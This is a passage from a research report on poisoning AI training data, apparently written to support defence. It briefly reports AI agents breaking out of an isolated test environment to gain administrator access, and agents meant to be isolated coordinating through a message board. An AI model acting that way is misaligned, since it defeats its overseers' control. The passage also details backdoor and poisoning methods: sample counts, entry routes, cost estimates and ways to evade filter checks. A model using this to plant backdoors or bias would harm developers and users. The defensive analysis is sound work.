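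The best-documented insider cases involve theft. Reese and colleagues list former employees accused of taking code or trade secrets from Tesla, Google and Yahoo. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that a federal judge upheld a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets but acquitted him of espionage. These cases show that insiders can reach material a company wants to protect, but stealing that material doesn't require altering it.

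A criminal case in Beijing comes closer, because the engineer damaged training data. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes how his company moved his department's files to a new group of servers in 2024 and told staff they were no longer allowed to use the old one. His old login still worked, and he used it to delete a folder of another department's models and training data. The command ran for more than 17 hours and affected about 89 terabytes before the company stopped it. In June 2026 a court rejected his appeal against a sentence of five years and ten months. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), citing China's top prosecution office, calls it the city's first criminal case over damage to AI models.

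The deletion halted the other department's projects, so the company was bound to notice. Deleting data isn't poisoning it, but someone who can delete a folder can usually edit the files in it too. Altering a few thousand labels would not have stopped anyone's work, so the company might not have noticed.

People most often cite the case of an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as an example of insider poisoning. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed him in August. According to a translation published by Futurism, it said he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project run by its advertising technology team. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* reports that ByteDance denied reports of more than $10 million in damage and said that its commercial operations and large language models were unaffected. The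 company did not say that he had altered any training data.

ByteDance gave more detail that November, when it sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on the lawsuit and said an internal notice had accused him of tampering with code because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. He repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company dated the tampering to June and July.

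In October 2026 Tian Keyu, an intern fired by ByteDance, told a podcast that he had interfered with a colleague's programs about five times in ten days, making them stop or freeze. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that a court had ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the claim for 8 million, and that ByteDance has appealed. Former colleagues responded to the podcast with a document alleging that he disrupted two projects over about four months.

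Only one part of their account concerns stored training data. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) relays an allegation that he altered an image generator's text features, the lists of numbers that represent captions, which left the generator unable to learn which words went with which pictures. The outlet stresses that this is one side's account and that he had not publicly responded to these new claims when it published. Even if the allegation is true, the model failed to train rather than acquiring a backdoor or a hidden bias. The case is therefore weak evidence of data poisoning, though it is good evidence that an intern can interfere with training.

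Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Banerjee and Aarne do count one real backdoor, which a security researcher with no inside access created in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The lack of a confirmed insider case is only mildly reassuring, since a successful insider attack might look like an ordinary fault in the data.

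### Degrading a shared synthetic dataset

When an organisation shares synthetic data in place of private records, insiders have unusual freedom because the receiver has nothing to compare it with. The owner of the real data or a specialist provider generates the synthetic version. In *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage the owner, the provider or an intruder in their systems could do.

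They used three kinds of generator and three tabular datasets of 21,000 to 50,000 records each, covering income, law students and personal loans. In one attack, they reversed some of the labels in the real data before training the generator. They then trained three common types of classifier on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones. The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with classifiers trained on untampered synthetic data.

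| Labels reversed | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.3% | −4.7% | −2.9% |
| 30% | −2.1% | −9.4% | −4.3% |
| 50% | −43.2% | −41.0% | −44.0% |

These figures suggest that the generators tolerated a fair number of wrong labels, although Liu and colleagues conclude that even small changes can do substantial harm. Reversing 10% of the labels means altering thousands of records, and it reduced accuracy by less than 5%. The collapse at 50% is to be expected. If half of all yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, they contain no information, and a classifier that used to be right 85% of the time would be right about half the time.

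A second attack kept only the most informative columns of the real data and suppressed the others. Accuracy fell by 22% to 25% when Liu and colleagues kept half of the columns, but by only 2% to 12% when they kept a tenth, which they describe as the more aggressive version. These results are averages over nine combinations of dataset and generator, so one or two unusually large drops may account for the difference.

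The provider can reduce classifiers' accuracy without altering the real data. Training the generator for 10 rounds instead of 100 reduced accuracy by 1% to 2%, which a receiver would probably attribute to the normal limits of synthetic data. Doubling every number in the finished dataset reduced the accuracy of logistic regression by 18%, but that of the other two classifiers by less than 2%. The most damaging method, replacing the real data with random numbers, reduced the neural network's accuracy by 56%, which many receivers would notice.

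Statistical distance was a poor guide to the damage. Keeping a tenth of the columns increased one measure of the distance between real and synthetic data nearly seven times as much as keeping half, but reduced accuracy less. If the owner lets an auditor compare the two datasets, the auditor should therefore also train a classifier on each. Liu and colleagues recommend tracking where the data came from, auditing the generator's settings and checking the output for consistency, but they tested none of these. They also tested only attacks that make the data generally worse. An owner who wanted the data to link a disease to one sex would have all the access needed, and less reason to accept a drop in accuracy that might reveal the change.

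### AI agents with write access

An AI agent that cleans data or writes training examples may have the same write access as the engineer who started it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) therefore treats insiders and misbehaving models as parallel threats. Either could poison the synthetic data, practice tasks or tests used to train the next model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models.

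OpenAI reports that in July 2026 its agents broke out of an isolated test environment and gained administrator access to part of the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems and does not mention any change to training data in its description of the intrusion. The outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covered a related attack on Hugging Face but not this one. The incident is evidence that agents can gain an insider's access, but not that they have poisoned any data.

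### Internal controls

No single control works against everyone with access, so a defender should check each control against the list of people and programs that can write to the data.

| Control | Whom it stops | Whom it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Separated duties | An employee, contractor or agent who tries to change data outside their own task | Someone who tampers within their own task, or an administrator who can grant themselves access |
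| Two-person approval | An employee, agent or stolen login acting alone | Two people working together, an executive who puts pressure on the approver, or a supplier whose file was already poisoned |
| Append-only logs | Nobody directly, though they deter employees and contractors who expect an investigation | An outsider using a stolen login, who leaves someone else's name |
| Signed dataset versions | Anyone who changes the data after signing, including engineers and agents | Anyone who changed it earlier, or who can use the signing key |
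| Rebuild from source | Anyone who changed the data between its arrival and training | Annotators and suppliers whose poison was in the source |

Separating duties means that the people who edit data do not also write the filters, approve changes or sign the result. Banerjee and Aarne suggest also splitting the filters between teams, so that few people understand the whole process. They admit that this slows the work, may make the filters worse and gives more power to the few who still know everything. They also suggest planting samples that the filters ought to catch, which is an easy way to check whether someone has weakened a filter. An insider who knows which samples were planted can make sure the filter still catches them while weakening it for everything else, so the person who plants them should not work on the filters.

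Access also has to end when people no longer need it. The Beijing company told its staff to stop using the old servers but left at least one login working. An expiry date on each account is more reliable than telling people to stop using it, especially for contractors.

How well two-person approval works depends on what the second person sees. Suppose the engineer with access to the chest images asks to "correct" 1,000 diagnoses, changing 500 from healthy to ill and 500 from ill to healthy. The number of ill patients stays at 5,000, and a reviewer who looks at a few of the changes will find plausible diagnoses. A table of diagnosis by sex, before and after the change, would show women's share of ill patients rising from 50% to 60%. The approver should also compare some of the changes with the original records.

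A second AI agent is a poor substitute for a second person. Two copies of one model may make the same mistakes, and isolating them is difficult. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated through a message board. Requiring a person to approve every change would use up much of the time agents save, so a team might let agents write freely to a scratch copy and require human approval only to move changes into the training corpus.

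Logs are most useful when somebody outside the team reads them. The former intern's colleagues at ByteDance say that login records led them to him after he had spent months attending the team's troubleshooting meetings, where he could follow its suspicions. A developer can store logs on media that nobody can overwrite, and give every agent its own account so that its changes don't appear under an engineer's name. A log entry identifies only an account, so after a suspicious change the developer still has to establish whether the account's owner was using it.

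As with hashes, a signature helps only if the training software checks it. The signing key belongs with someone who can't edit the data. Otherwise an engineer, or an intruder with that engineer's login, could alter the corpus and sign it again. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend recomputing the hashes regularly, which would reveal a change to stored data before the next training run.

In a rebuild, a second team uses the original sources and the record of every processing step to assemble the corpus again on separate computers, then compares the two versions. For the chest images, the team would need a new hospital export, the reviewed version of the open dataset, the saved web images and the annotators' labels as delivered. If an engineer had changed 1,000 diagnoses in the shared folder, those 1,000 records would not match. The ByteDance allegations include a small example, in which the image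 project reportedly recovered after a researcher stopped using the shared storage, downloaded fresh files from their public source and locked them.

The second team must also review the processing code, because a rebuild with tampered code would reproduce the tampering. Synthetic data is harder to rebuild exactly, since generators use random numbers. Unless the developer saved the settings that fix those numbers, the team can compare only overall patterns, such as how often each pair of features occurs. Rebuilding all of a large corpus is expensive, but rebuilding a random sample of records would catch widespread changes. A sample of 300 of the 10,000 chest images would contain about 30 of the engineer's altered diagnoses.

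Reese and colleagues point to Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a model for limiting what insiders can do. Its computing environments are short-lived, so an insider's changes to one disappear when the system replaces it. This would help against tampered software on a training machine, but a poisoned dataset in permanent storage would remain.

People outside a company will rarely get to read about these controls. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their insider defenses to regulators in confidence, because a published description could help an insider evade them. Someone who wants to use a company's dataset therefore has to ask the company about its controls. The company can say, without helping an attacker much, whether one person can both edit and sign the data, when another team last rebuilt it, and how many records failed to match.

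## Estimating how much poisoned data an attacker needs

An insider who can write to the finished corpus can change almost any amount of data, but most outsiders can supply only a little. Whether an outsider's attack is realistic depends on how much poisoned data it needs, and published figures range from about 20 examples to a tenth of the training data.

### Why some studies count and others give percentages

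Much of this range comes from differences in the attacker's aim, which determines how much clean data contradicts the poison. A backdoor's trigger is usually rare in normal data, so the attacker supplies nearly every example of it that the model sees. Adding another billion clean documents makes little difference if none contains the trigger. For a backdoor, the number of poisoned documents is therefore more useful than their share of the training data.

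By contrast, the number of poisoned examples needed to shift an association between two common features grows with the corpus, because a large part of the clean data bears on that association. In the chest-image corpus, every image of a woman is evidence about how often women are ill. The engineer who wanted illness rates of 60% in women and 40% in men had to change 1,000 of the 10,000 diagnoses. In a corpus of 10 million images, the same shift would take a million changes, which is still 10% of the data. One study of associative poisoning found detectable effects only when more than about 10% of the data was poisoned.

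Many targets fall between these two. Only a small part of a corpus mentions dragons, or compares Boeing with Airbus, so an attacker who targets one of these subjects competes only with that part. Even a tiny share of poison in the corpus can make up much of what the model learns about the subject.

### The 250-document result

Earlier work on pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would work instead. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions, which taught the model to produce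 gibberish after a trigger.

The team measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as a language model assigns a text lower probability. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model at its standard corpus size and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share the attacker needed was about 22 times smaller for the largest model.

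Fine-tuning followed a similar pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and only about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is unreliable for much larger datasets.

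The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on training settings that an outsider doesn't control. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. As they lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, the number of examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

The figure of 250 may not hold for every attack or model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Current commercial models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, and their developers train them further before release.

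### More complicated backdoors

Backdoors that make an agent carry out a specific action seem to need more poisoned data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent carry out an extra, malicious action. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, but it often did from about 1,000 or more.

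Those thresholds are not sharp. In one setting near the boundary, four runs that differed only in their random starting point had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Clean data also helped the attacker, as in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the backdoor stayed inactive on nearly all requests without the trigger in 31 of 36 models. When poisoned examples were in the majority, this was true of only 7 of 27 models, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

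Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted an agent backdoor much earlier, in pretraining. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, trained models of three sizes on it, and then used only clean data to turn each into an agent. A successful backdoor made the agent issue a command that would let the attacker run code on the user's computer. They tried one kind of trigger that could occur in a user's ordinary work and another that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it.

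| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, per try | Planted trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Planted trigger, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of about 92% is the share of prompts for which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. That measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but a single try worked about half the time. All three model sizes trained on the same amount of poison, so the increase comes from model size. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, although their largest model is far too small to confirm this.

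The wording of the poison mattered as much as the amount. With a different style of document at the same poison rate, the best result was 3.2%. A poison rate is therefore meaningful only for a particular style of document.

At a poison rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent still issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. This test used the weaker, planted trigger. The agent issued the command on 0.07% of all tries, and never on the same tasks without the trigger. At 20 times the poison rate, it issued the command on fewer prompts, 0.8%, but each figure comes from one training run, so the difference is probably noise. A trace of the backdoor can therefore survive, but few attackers could rely on it.

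With 250 documents, the success rate was zero at every size tested. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' findings, because the behaviour here was harder to learn and the documents were shorter. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, compared with roughly 200 in this experiment, so 2,500 of the shorter documents contain about as many poisoned tokens as 250 of the longer ones. Defenders therefore need to know the length of the poisoned documents as well as their number.

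### What later training removes

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison from pretraining survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens and trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning and DPO on clean data, three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable. The models produced gibberish or revealed private instructions when given a trigger, and they favoured certain products and false facts without one. The gibberish also survived when only 0.001% of the corpus, or a million tokens, was poisoned.

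The behaviour that did not survive was obeying harmful requests when a trigger was present. One possible reason is that safety training directly contradicts it by teaching the model to refuse many harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason, that their models were not capable enough to learn the behaviour.

Souly and colleagues trained one of their models on German questions answered in English, which nearly eliminated a backdoor that made the model switch to German. These examples teach the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted would include suitable ones only by luck. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, ordinary clean training had almost no effect on the backdoor. The success rate for the ordinary trigger was 92.0% after the first stage of later training and 92.7% after the last.

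### False claims and preferences

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested misinformation that needs no trigger. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced a million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output increased by 4.8%. Scores on standard tests did not change, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, so a developer relying on them would have missed the damage.

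TechSpot also quotes the team as saying that attacking a larger model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. They reached this estimate by assuming that 20 times as much training data requires 20 times as many articles. If the number of articles matters more than their share of the training data, as it does for backdoors, far fewer might be enough.

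Results from Graf and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned tokens may matter for preferences too. They trained models to favour one company over another. One base model had 65 million parameters and a poison rate of 0.01%, and another had 709 million and a rate of 0.001%. Both were trained on 260,000 to 285,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences moved by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, despite the tenfold difference in poison rate. This isn't a clean test, because the larger model may learn more from each example. Vaccines are also a harder target than a comparison between two companies, because the web contains so much genuine writing about them.

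It is also unclear how long a planted preference lasts. In Graf and colleagues' larger models, most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues found a consistent bias after similar training in models up to five times as large, though they used 100 pairs of products or facts instead of three pairs of companies. Developers therefore can't count on larger models losing such preferences.

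Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, but nearly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. Later work still relies heavily on their experiment. A review of security in health systems, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, cites it to argue that the clinical stakes are "not theoretical". The experiment shows that such poisoning can work, but not that anyone has poisoned a medical model in use.

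### Image generators

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) showed in *Nightshade* that an attacker could corrupt a single concept in an image generator with few pictures. They needed 500 to 1,000 ordinary mislabeled pictures, such as cats captioned as dogs. When they altered the pictures in ways people can't see, fewer than 100 were enough to control what Stable Diffusion XL drew for a chosen word. The damage also spread to related words, so a user could not avoid it by rephrasing the request. The team proposed the method as a way for artists to deter companies from training on their work without permission.

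Shan and colleagues attribute the small number of poisoned images needed to how rarely any one concept occurs in training data. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, only 0.1% of captions contain the word "dog". This rarity only partly explains the result, because 0.1% of 600 million is 600,000 pictures, and 100 poisoned ones would be a tiny fraction of them. Such a small number is more plausible when a developer updates an existing model with a smaller batch of new pictures, which is one of the two situations the team considered. A batch of 100,000 would contain about 100 dog pictures, so 100 poisoned pictures would equal the number of clean ones.

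Developers have since gained a possible defense. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a tool called LightShed, which estimates the hidden alteration in a picture, subtracts it and scores how likely the picture is to contain one. This should make Nightshade less effective against a developer who screens every picture. LightShed cannot detect unaltered pictures with false captions, but a program that compares pictures with their captions could catch many of those.

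### What 250 documents would cost

Graf and colleagues combined the 250-document result with their own estimate of the inclusion probability for comments, which is 0.13% of crawled pages:

pages needed = documents needed / inclusion probability = 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

Allowing for error, they put the range at 100,000 to a million pages and consider that within reach of automated commenting.

An attacker would need to post far fewer than 190,000 comments, because they would skip the pages without comments. About 4% of comments planted on the other pages reach the corpus, so getting 250 of them in would take about 6,300 posts. Only 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, so the attacker would have to find about 28,000 pages with comments, and spam filters would raise that number further.

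In other ways the calculation is too optimistic for the attacker. Souly and colleagues used whole documents, while the planted comments averaged about 37 words, or 50 tokens. The planted behaviour was also gibberish, and when a developer has a language model rewrite the web text, only 1.2% of documents keep that kind of poison. The answer changes greatly with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Comments the attacker must post |
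|---|---|
| 250 short comments work as well as 250 documents | 6,300 |
| The same, using only English-language pages | 2,600 |
| The model needs as many poisoned tokens as in the original test | 210,000 |
| 250 short comments are enough, but the developer rewrites the text | 530,000 |

If the model needs the full number of tokens and the developer also rewrites the text, the attacker would have to post nearly 18 million comments.

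Souly and colleagues provide some evidence for the lower figures. When they packed more poisoned examples into each training step, it took more of them in total to poison the model. They suspect that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps, in which case many short comments could work well. But none of these teams trained a model on pages containing 250 poisoned comments, so combining the 250-document result with the inclusion estimate does not yet give a reliable estimate of how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

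The inclusion estimate applies better to Graf and colleagues' own test of company preferences, because they used similarly short texts in both. At a poison rate of 0.001%, their largest model was trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, equivalent to roughly 10,000 comments. An attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many into a corpus, which is a lot of work for an effect that mostly disappeared after instruction tuning.

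### Which route could supply each amount

Zhang and colleagues argued that an outsider could poison 0.1% of a pretraining corpus through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they used, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that malicious edits could get into the snapshot for 6.5% of articles. The product of those figures is almost 0.3%. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of documents, so the same calculation gives about 0.004%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would need roughly 3,800 well-timed edits, and Wikipedia would probably ban the accounts long before the attacker finished.

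Publishing new pages is easier than editing other people's. Alber and colleagues' estimate of 40,000 articles is about the number of English-language Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl. An organised group can produce that much text and get it crawled, although the developer's filters would remove much of it.

For images, an attacker can publish new pictures or buy expired domains. Buying the domains that host 0.01% of LAION-400M would cost $60 a year and give the attacker control of 40,000 images. If "dog" is as common there as in LAION-Aesthetic, about 40 of the images would have the word in their captions, fewer than the 50 to 100 altered pictures that Shan and colleagues used. A somewhat larger purchase would supply enough pictures, but they would have little effect if the developer trained on the whole collection at once.

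The table compares the amounts with the four entry routes. The judgments assume that the developer has no special defenses.

| Amount and aim | Open data collection | Crowdsourcing | Tainted release | Insider or illicit access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents in pretraining, for a gibberish backdoor | Plausible, if short texts work | Unlikely, since annotators rarely write pretraining data | Plausible | Easy |
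| 20 to 1,000 fine-tuning examples, for a backdoor | Unlikely, since little of this data comes straight from the web | Plausible where contributors write whole examples | Plausible | Easy |
| About 100 altered images, for one concept | Plausible when a developer updates a model with a small batch | Plausible only if contributors supply images | Plausible | Easy |
| 0.001% of pretraining tokens, for false medical claims | Plausible for an organised group with its own websites | Unlikely | Plausible | Easy |
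| 0.1% of pretraining tokens, for an agent backdoor that often works | Difficult, at about 500,000 documents even in a small corpus | Unlikely | Plausible if the dataset is large | Possible, but harder to hide |
| About 10% of the data, for an association between common features | Unrealistic in a large corpus | Plausible if the crowd labels much of a small corpus | Plausible if the release is a large part of the corpus | Possible |

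The amounts in the bottom row are out of reach for most outsiders only when the corpus is large. The chest-image corpus has 10,000 images, so 10% is 1,000. The publisher of the open dataset could reach that by altering a quarter of its 4,000 images. The annotators would have to falsify one in six of their 6,000 diagnoses, which would take many people working together or a few who do most of the labelling. The owners of the expired domains could not reach 1,000 because they have only about ten images between them.

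## Tracing an altered association from training data to generated data

An attacker who alters a tenth of a training corpus can change which features occur together in it. This affects users of synthetic data only if the generator reproduces the change. Mohus and colleagues worked out the mathematics of associative poisoning, then measured how much of the change in the training data appeared in generated images.

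### The calculation for two yes-or-no features

Two yes-or-no features divide a dataset into four groups. Let a, b, c and d be the groups' shares of the data, which add up to 1. The attacker chooses an amount ε (epsilon), adds it to the shares of the two groups where the features agree, and subtracts it from the shares of the two where they differ.

| | Second feature absent | Second feature present | Total |
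|---|---|---|---|
| First feature absent | a + ε | b − ε | a + b |
| First feature present | c − ε | d + ε | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | 1 |

ε cancels out in every row and column, so the totals, which are the marginal probabilities, don't change, and each feature stays as common as it was. Since no group can have a negative share, ε can't exceed the smaller of b and c. A negative ε makes the features occur together less often, and its absolute value can't exceed the smaller of a and d.

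The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the association on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for independent features:

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The denominator contains only marginal probabilities, so the attack doesn't affect it. The numerator becomes

(a + ε)(d + ε) − (b − ε)(c − ε) = ad − bc + ε(a + b + c + d) = ad − bc + ε

If the features are independent, ad − bc is zero and the MCC grows in proportion to ε. If they are already associated, an attacker who sets ε to bc − ad removes the association.

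Mutual information (MI) measures how much one feature reveals about the other. It is calculated by multiplying each of the four groups' shares by ln(share ÷ the share expected under independence) and adding the results, and its unit is the nat. MI is zero for independent features and positive for any association, whatever its direction. If two features rarely occur together and an attacker steadily increases how often they do, MI therefore falls to zero before it rises, while the MCC rises throughout.

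### The calculation for the chest images

Suppose an attacker chooses ε = 0.10 for the chest-image corpus, where sex and diagnosis are independent. They replace 1,000 images of healthy women with images of ill women, and 1,000 images of ill men with images of healthy men.

| Group | Images before | Images after | Joint probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men | 2,500 | 3,500 | 0.35 |
| Ill men | 2,500 | 1,500 | 0.15 |
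| Healthy women | 2,500 | 1,500 | 0.15 |
| Ill women | 2,500 | 3,500 | 0.35 |

Half of the images still show women and half still carry a positive diagnosis. But 70% of the women are now ill, compared with 30% of the men. The MCC is 0.10 / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4, and the MI is

2 × 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.25) + 2 × 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.25) ≈ 0.082 nats

The mutual information between two evenly split binary features can be at most 0.69 nats. A dishonest publisher who released only the records of ill women and healthy men, in equal numbers, would produce this maximum.

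The engineer who changed 1,000 diagnoses used an ε half as large. That halves the MCC to 0.2 but cuts the MI to about a quarter of its earlier value, 0.020 nats. Small shifts are therefore easier to overlook in MI than in MCC.

### Continuous features and larger sets

Some features vary by degree, such as the average amount of red or green in a picture. For these, Mohus and colleagues measure association with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which equals the MCC when both features are yes-or-no. The attacker sorts the images by the first feature, then swaps the second feature's values between neighbouring images wherever they are out of order. If one image has a red level of 0.2 and a green level of 0.7, and its neighbour has 0.8 and 0.3, swapping the green levels raises the correlation. The averages don't change because every value is still in the dataset. Repeating the swaps until both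 features are in the same order gives the highest correlation possible. Mohus and colleagues prove that no similar rule can guarantee a rise in MI, which depends on the rest of the data as well as the two images being swapped.

With more than two yes-or-no features, the attacker first sorts the data into groups that match on every feature except the chosen pair, then applies the two-feature method within each group. This leaves the associations between all other pairs unchanged. With the chest images, an attacker linking diagnosis to sex would not accidentally link it to age as well. This version requires a lot of data: with ten features, the other eight split the 10,000 images into 256 groups of about 39 on average. Mohus and colleagues did not test it because they expected to run out of suitable replacement images.

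### Experiments on faces and recipes

Mohus and colleagues tested the two-feature attack on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels, and Recipe1M, which pairs photographs of food with recipes. They trained two kinds of generator, both without text prompts. Diffusion-GAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. DDPM-IP is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps.

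The researchers trained ten generators on clean data and ten on poisoned data for each combination, because two training runs on the same data can give different results. Each generator took four to eight days to train on one graphics processor. Classifiers then labelled the generated images. The table shows the averages.

| Features | Generator | MCC, clean | MCC, poisoned | MI, clean | MI, poisoned |
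|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth and lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| High cheekbones and being male | Diffusion-GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 | 0.009 | 0.093 |
| Open mouth and lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 | 0.000 | 0.022 |
| High cheekbones and being male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Olive oil and eggs | Diffusion-GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
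| Vanilla extract and baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 | 0.000 | 0.031 |

The MCC rose in all six cases, and each rise was statistically significant. The rise for olive oil and eggs was tiny and left the association negative, which is why MI fell. The classifiers also recognised olive oil less reliably than any other feature, as one would expect, since it is hard to see in a photograph of a finished dish. There are no Recipe1M results for DDPM-IP because its training was unstable.

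These attacks were very large. For cheekbones and sex, Mohus and colleagues describe replacing 70,170 of the 121,599 training images, or 58%. The new images came from a held-back fifth of CelebA, about 40,500 images, and half of the replacements had to show men with high cheekbones. If the held-back images resembled the rest, only about 5,300 showed men with high cheekbones, so each would have to appear nearly seven times. The team probably did reuse images, because without duplicates the training set's MCC would have stayed just below zero, far from the GAN's 0.44.

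To find out how little data an attacker needs, Mohus and colleagues varied the share of CelebA that the attacker controlled from 0% to 30% in steps of 5%. They used Diffusion-GAN and the mouth and lipstick features, again with ten models per step. The rise in association was not significant at 5% (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test), but it was from 10% upwards. With so few models, the 5% result doesn't show that such an attack has no effect. The percentages are upper limits on the poison rate, because an attacker may not alter every image they control. Mohus and colleagues conclude that small amounts of poison can work, but 10% of a dataset is small only compared with their main attack.

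The results for continuous features were weaker. The team tried to strengthen or weaken the links between the average amounts of red, green and blue in CelebA images. Of six attacks on Diffusion-GAN, only the one that weakened the link between red and green had a significant effect. They repeated three of the attacks on DDPM-IP. Both attempts to weaken a link succeeded, but the attempt to strengthen the link between green and blue significantly weakened it instead. It also raised the average amounts of both colours, which a stealthy attack should not change. The average amounts of the three colours are already strongly correlated, so the attacker had little room to strengthen the links.

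### Why the generators weakened the association

Before the attack, 13% of the CelebA training images showed men with high cheekbones, 29% men without them, 32% women with them, and 26% women without them. Being male therefore had a mild negative association with having high cheekbones, with an MCC of about −0.25. Setting ε to 0.059, which means replacing about 14,000 images, would have removed this association.

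The main attack used the largest possible ε, 0.29, which made the poisoned training set 55% women without high cheekbones, 3% women with them and 42% men with them. Every man in the set therefore had high cheekbones, compared with only 5% of the women. The MCC of that dataset works out at about 0.94, but the generated images reached only 0.44 with Diffusion-GAN and 0.16 with DDPM-IP. The GANs passed on about half of the shift and the diffusion models about a fifth.

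The clean generators weakened the original association to a similar degree, from −0.25 to −0.135 and −0.063. The weakening therefore seems to come from the generators, or from how the team measured their output, rather than from the poisoning.

Mohus and colleagues offer two explanations. Generators learn to make convincing images, and training doesn't specifically reward them for getting the relationship between two features right. The classifiers also make mistakes, which weaken the measured association but not the real one. The second effect could be large. If a classifier is right about cheekbones 85% of the time and about sex 97% of the time, and its errors are random, the measured MCC would be only about two-thirds of the true MCC. A generator that had copied the 0.94 perfectly would then score 0.62.

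The frequency of high cheekbones also limited the MCC. It was 45% in the training data, but among the 20 Diffusion-GAN models it ranged from 5.8% to 50.6%, with a median of about 21%. If 21% of the generated faces have high cheekbones and 42% are men, the MCC can't exceed 0.61, even if every face with high cheekbones is a man's. This limit and the classifier's errors could together account for much of the GANs' shortfall, though their effects overlap and don't simply add up.

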